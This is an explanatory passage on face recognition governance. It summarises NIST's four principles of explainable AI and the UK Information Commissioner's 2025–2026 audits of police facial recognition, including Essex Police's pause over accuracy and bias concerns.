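NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is voluntary guidance for AI in general. Its principles are: (1) a system should give reasons for its output, (2) the reasons should make sense to their audience, (3) they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and (4) the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The second and third principles distinguish an explanation that makes sense from one that is accurate. A developer could use the fourth to justify restricting a release to the tested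 conditions, such as indoor gates with reference images less than five years old. The document doesn't set a minimum score for explanations.

### The UK Information Commissioner's audits

An official audit of face recognition may examine something different from a model's decision criteria. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, began auditing police use of the technology in 2025. When it announced the first audit, of the South Wales and Gwent forces, the ICO (2025) said data protection law requires any use of people's facial images to be lawful, fair and proportionate. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* notes that the regulator agreed the audit's scope with the two forces.

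By August 2026 the ICO had completed five audits of police forces and made 107 recommendations, according to its article *Facial recognition in policing*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. The auditors generally found that forces had documented a legal basis, and that they took care not to use more data than necessary in live deployments. They called for urgent improvements in senior oversight, staff training, record-keeping, and how forces source and store images for searches. They also told forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias, which leaves the technical testing to the police and their suppliers.

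Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition deployments over possible accuracy and bias problems before the auditors arrived, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms. The audit still found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live use and a "high" level for searches of stored images, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports. These ratings concern compliance with data protection law, so they don't contradict the force's doubts about accuracy. A police force that wants to know whether its software relies on lighting or headwear would have to commission a separate test.
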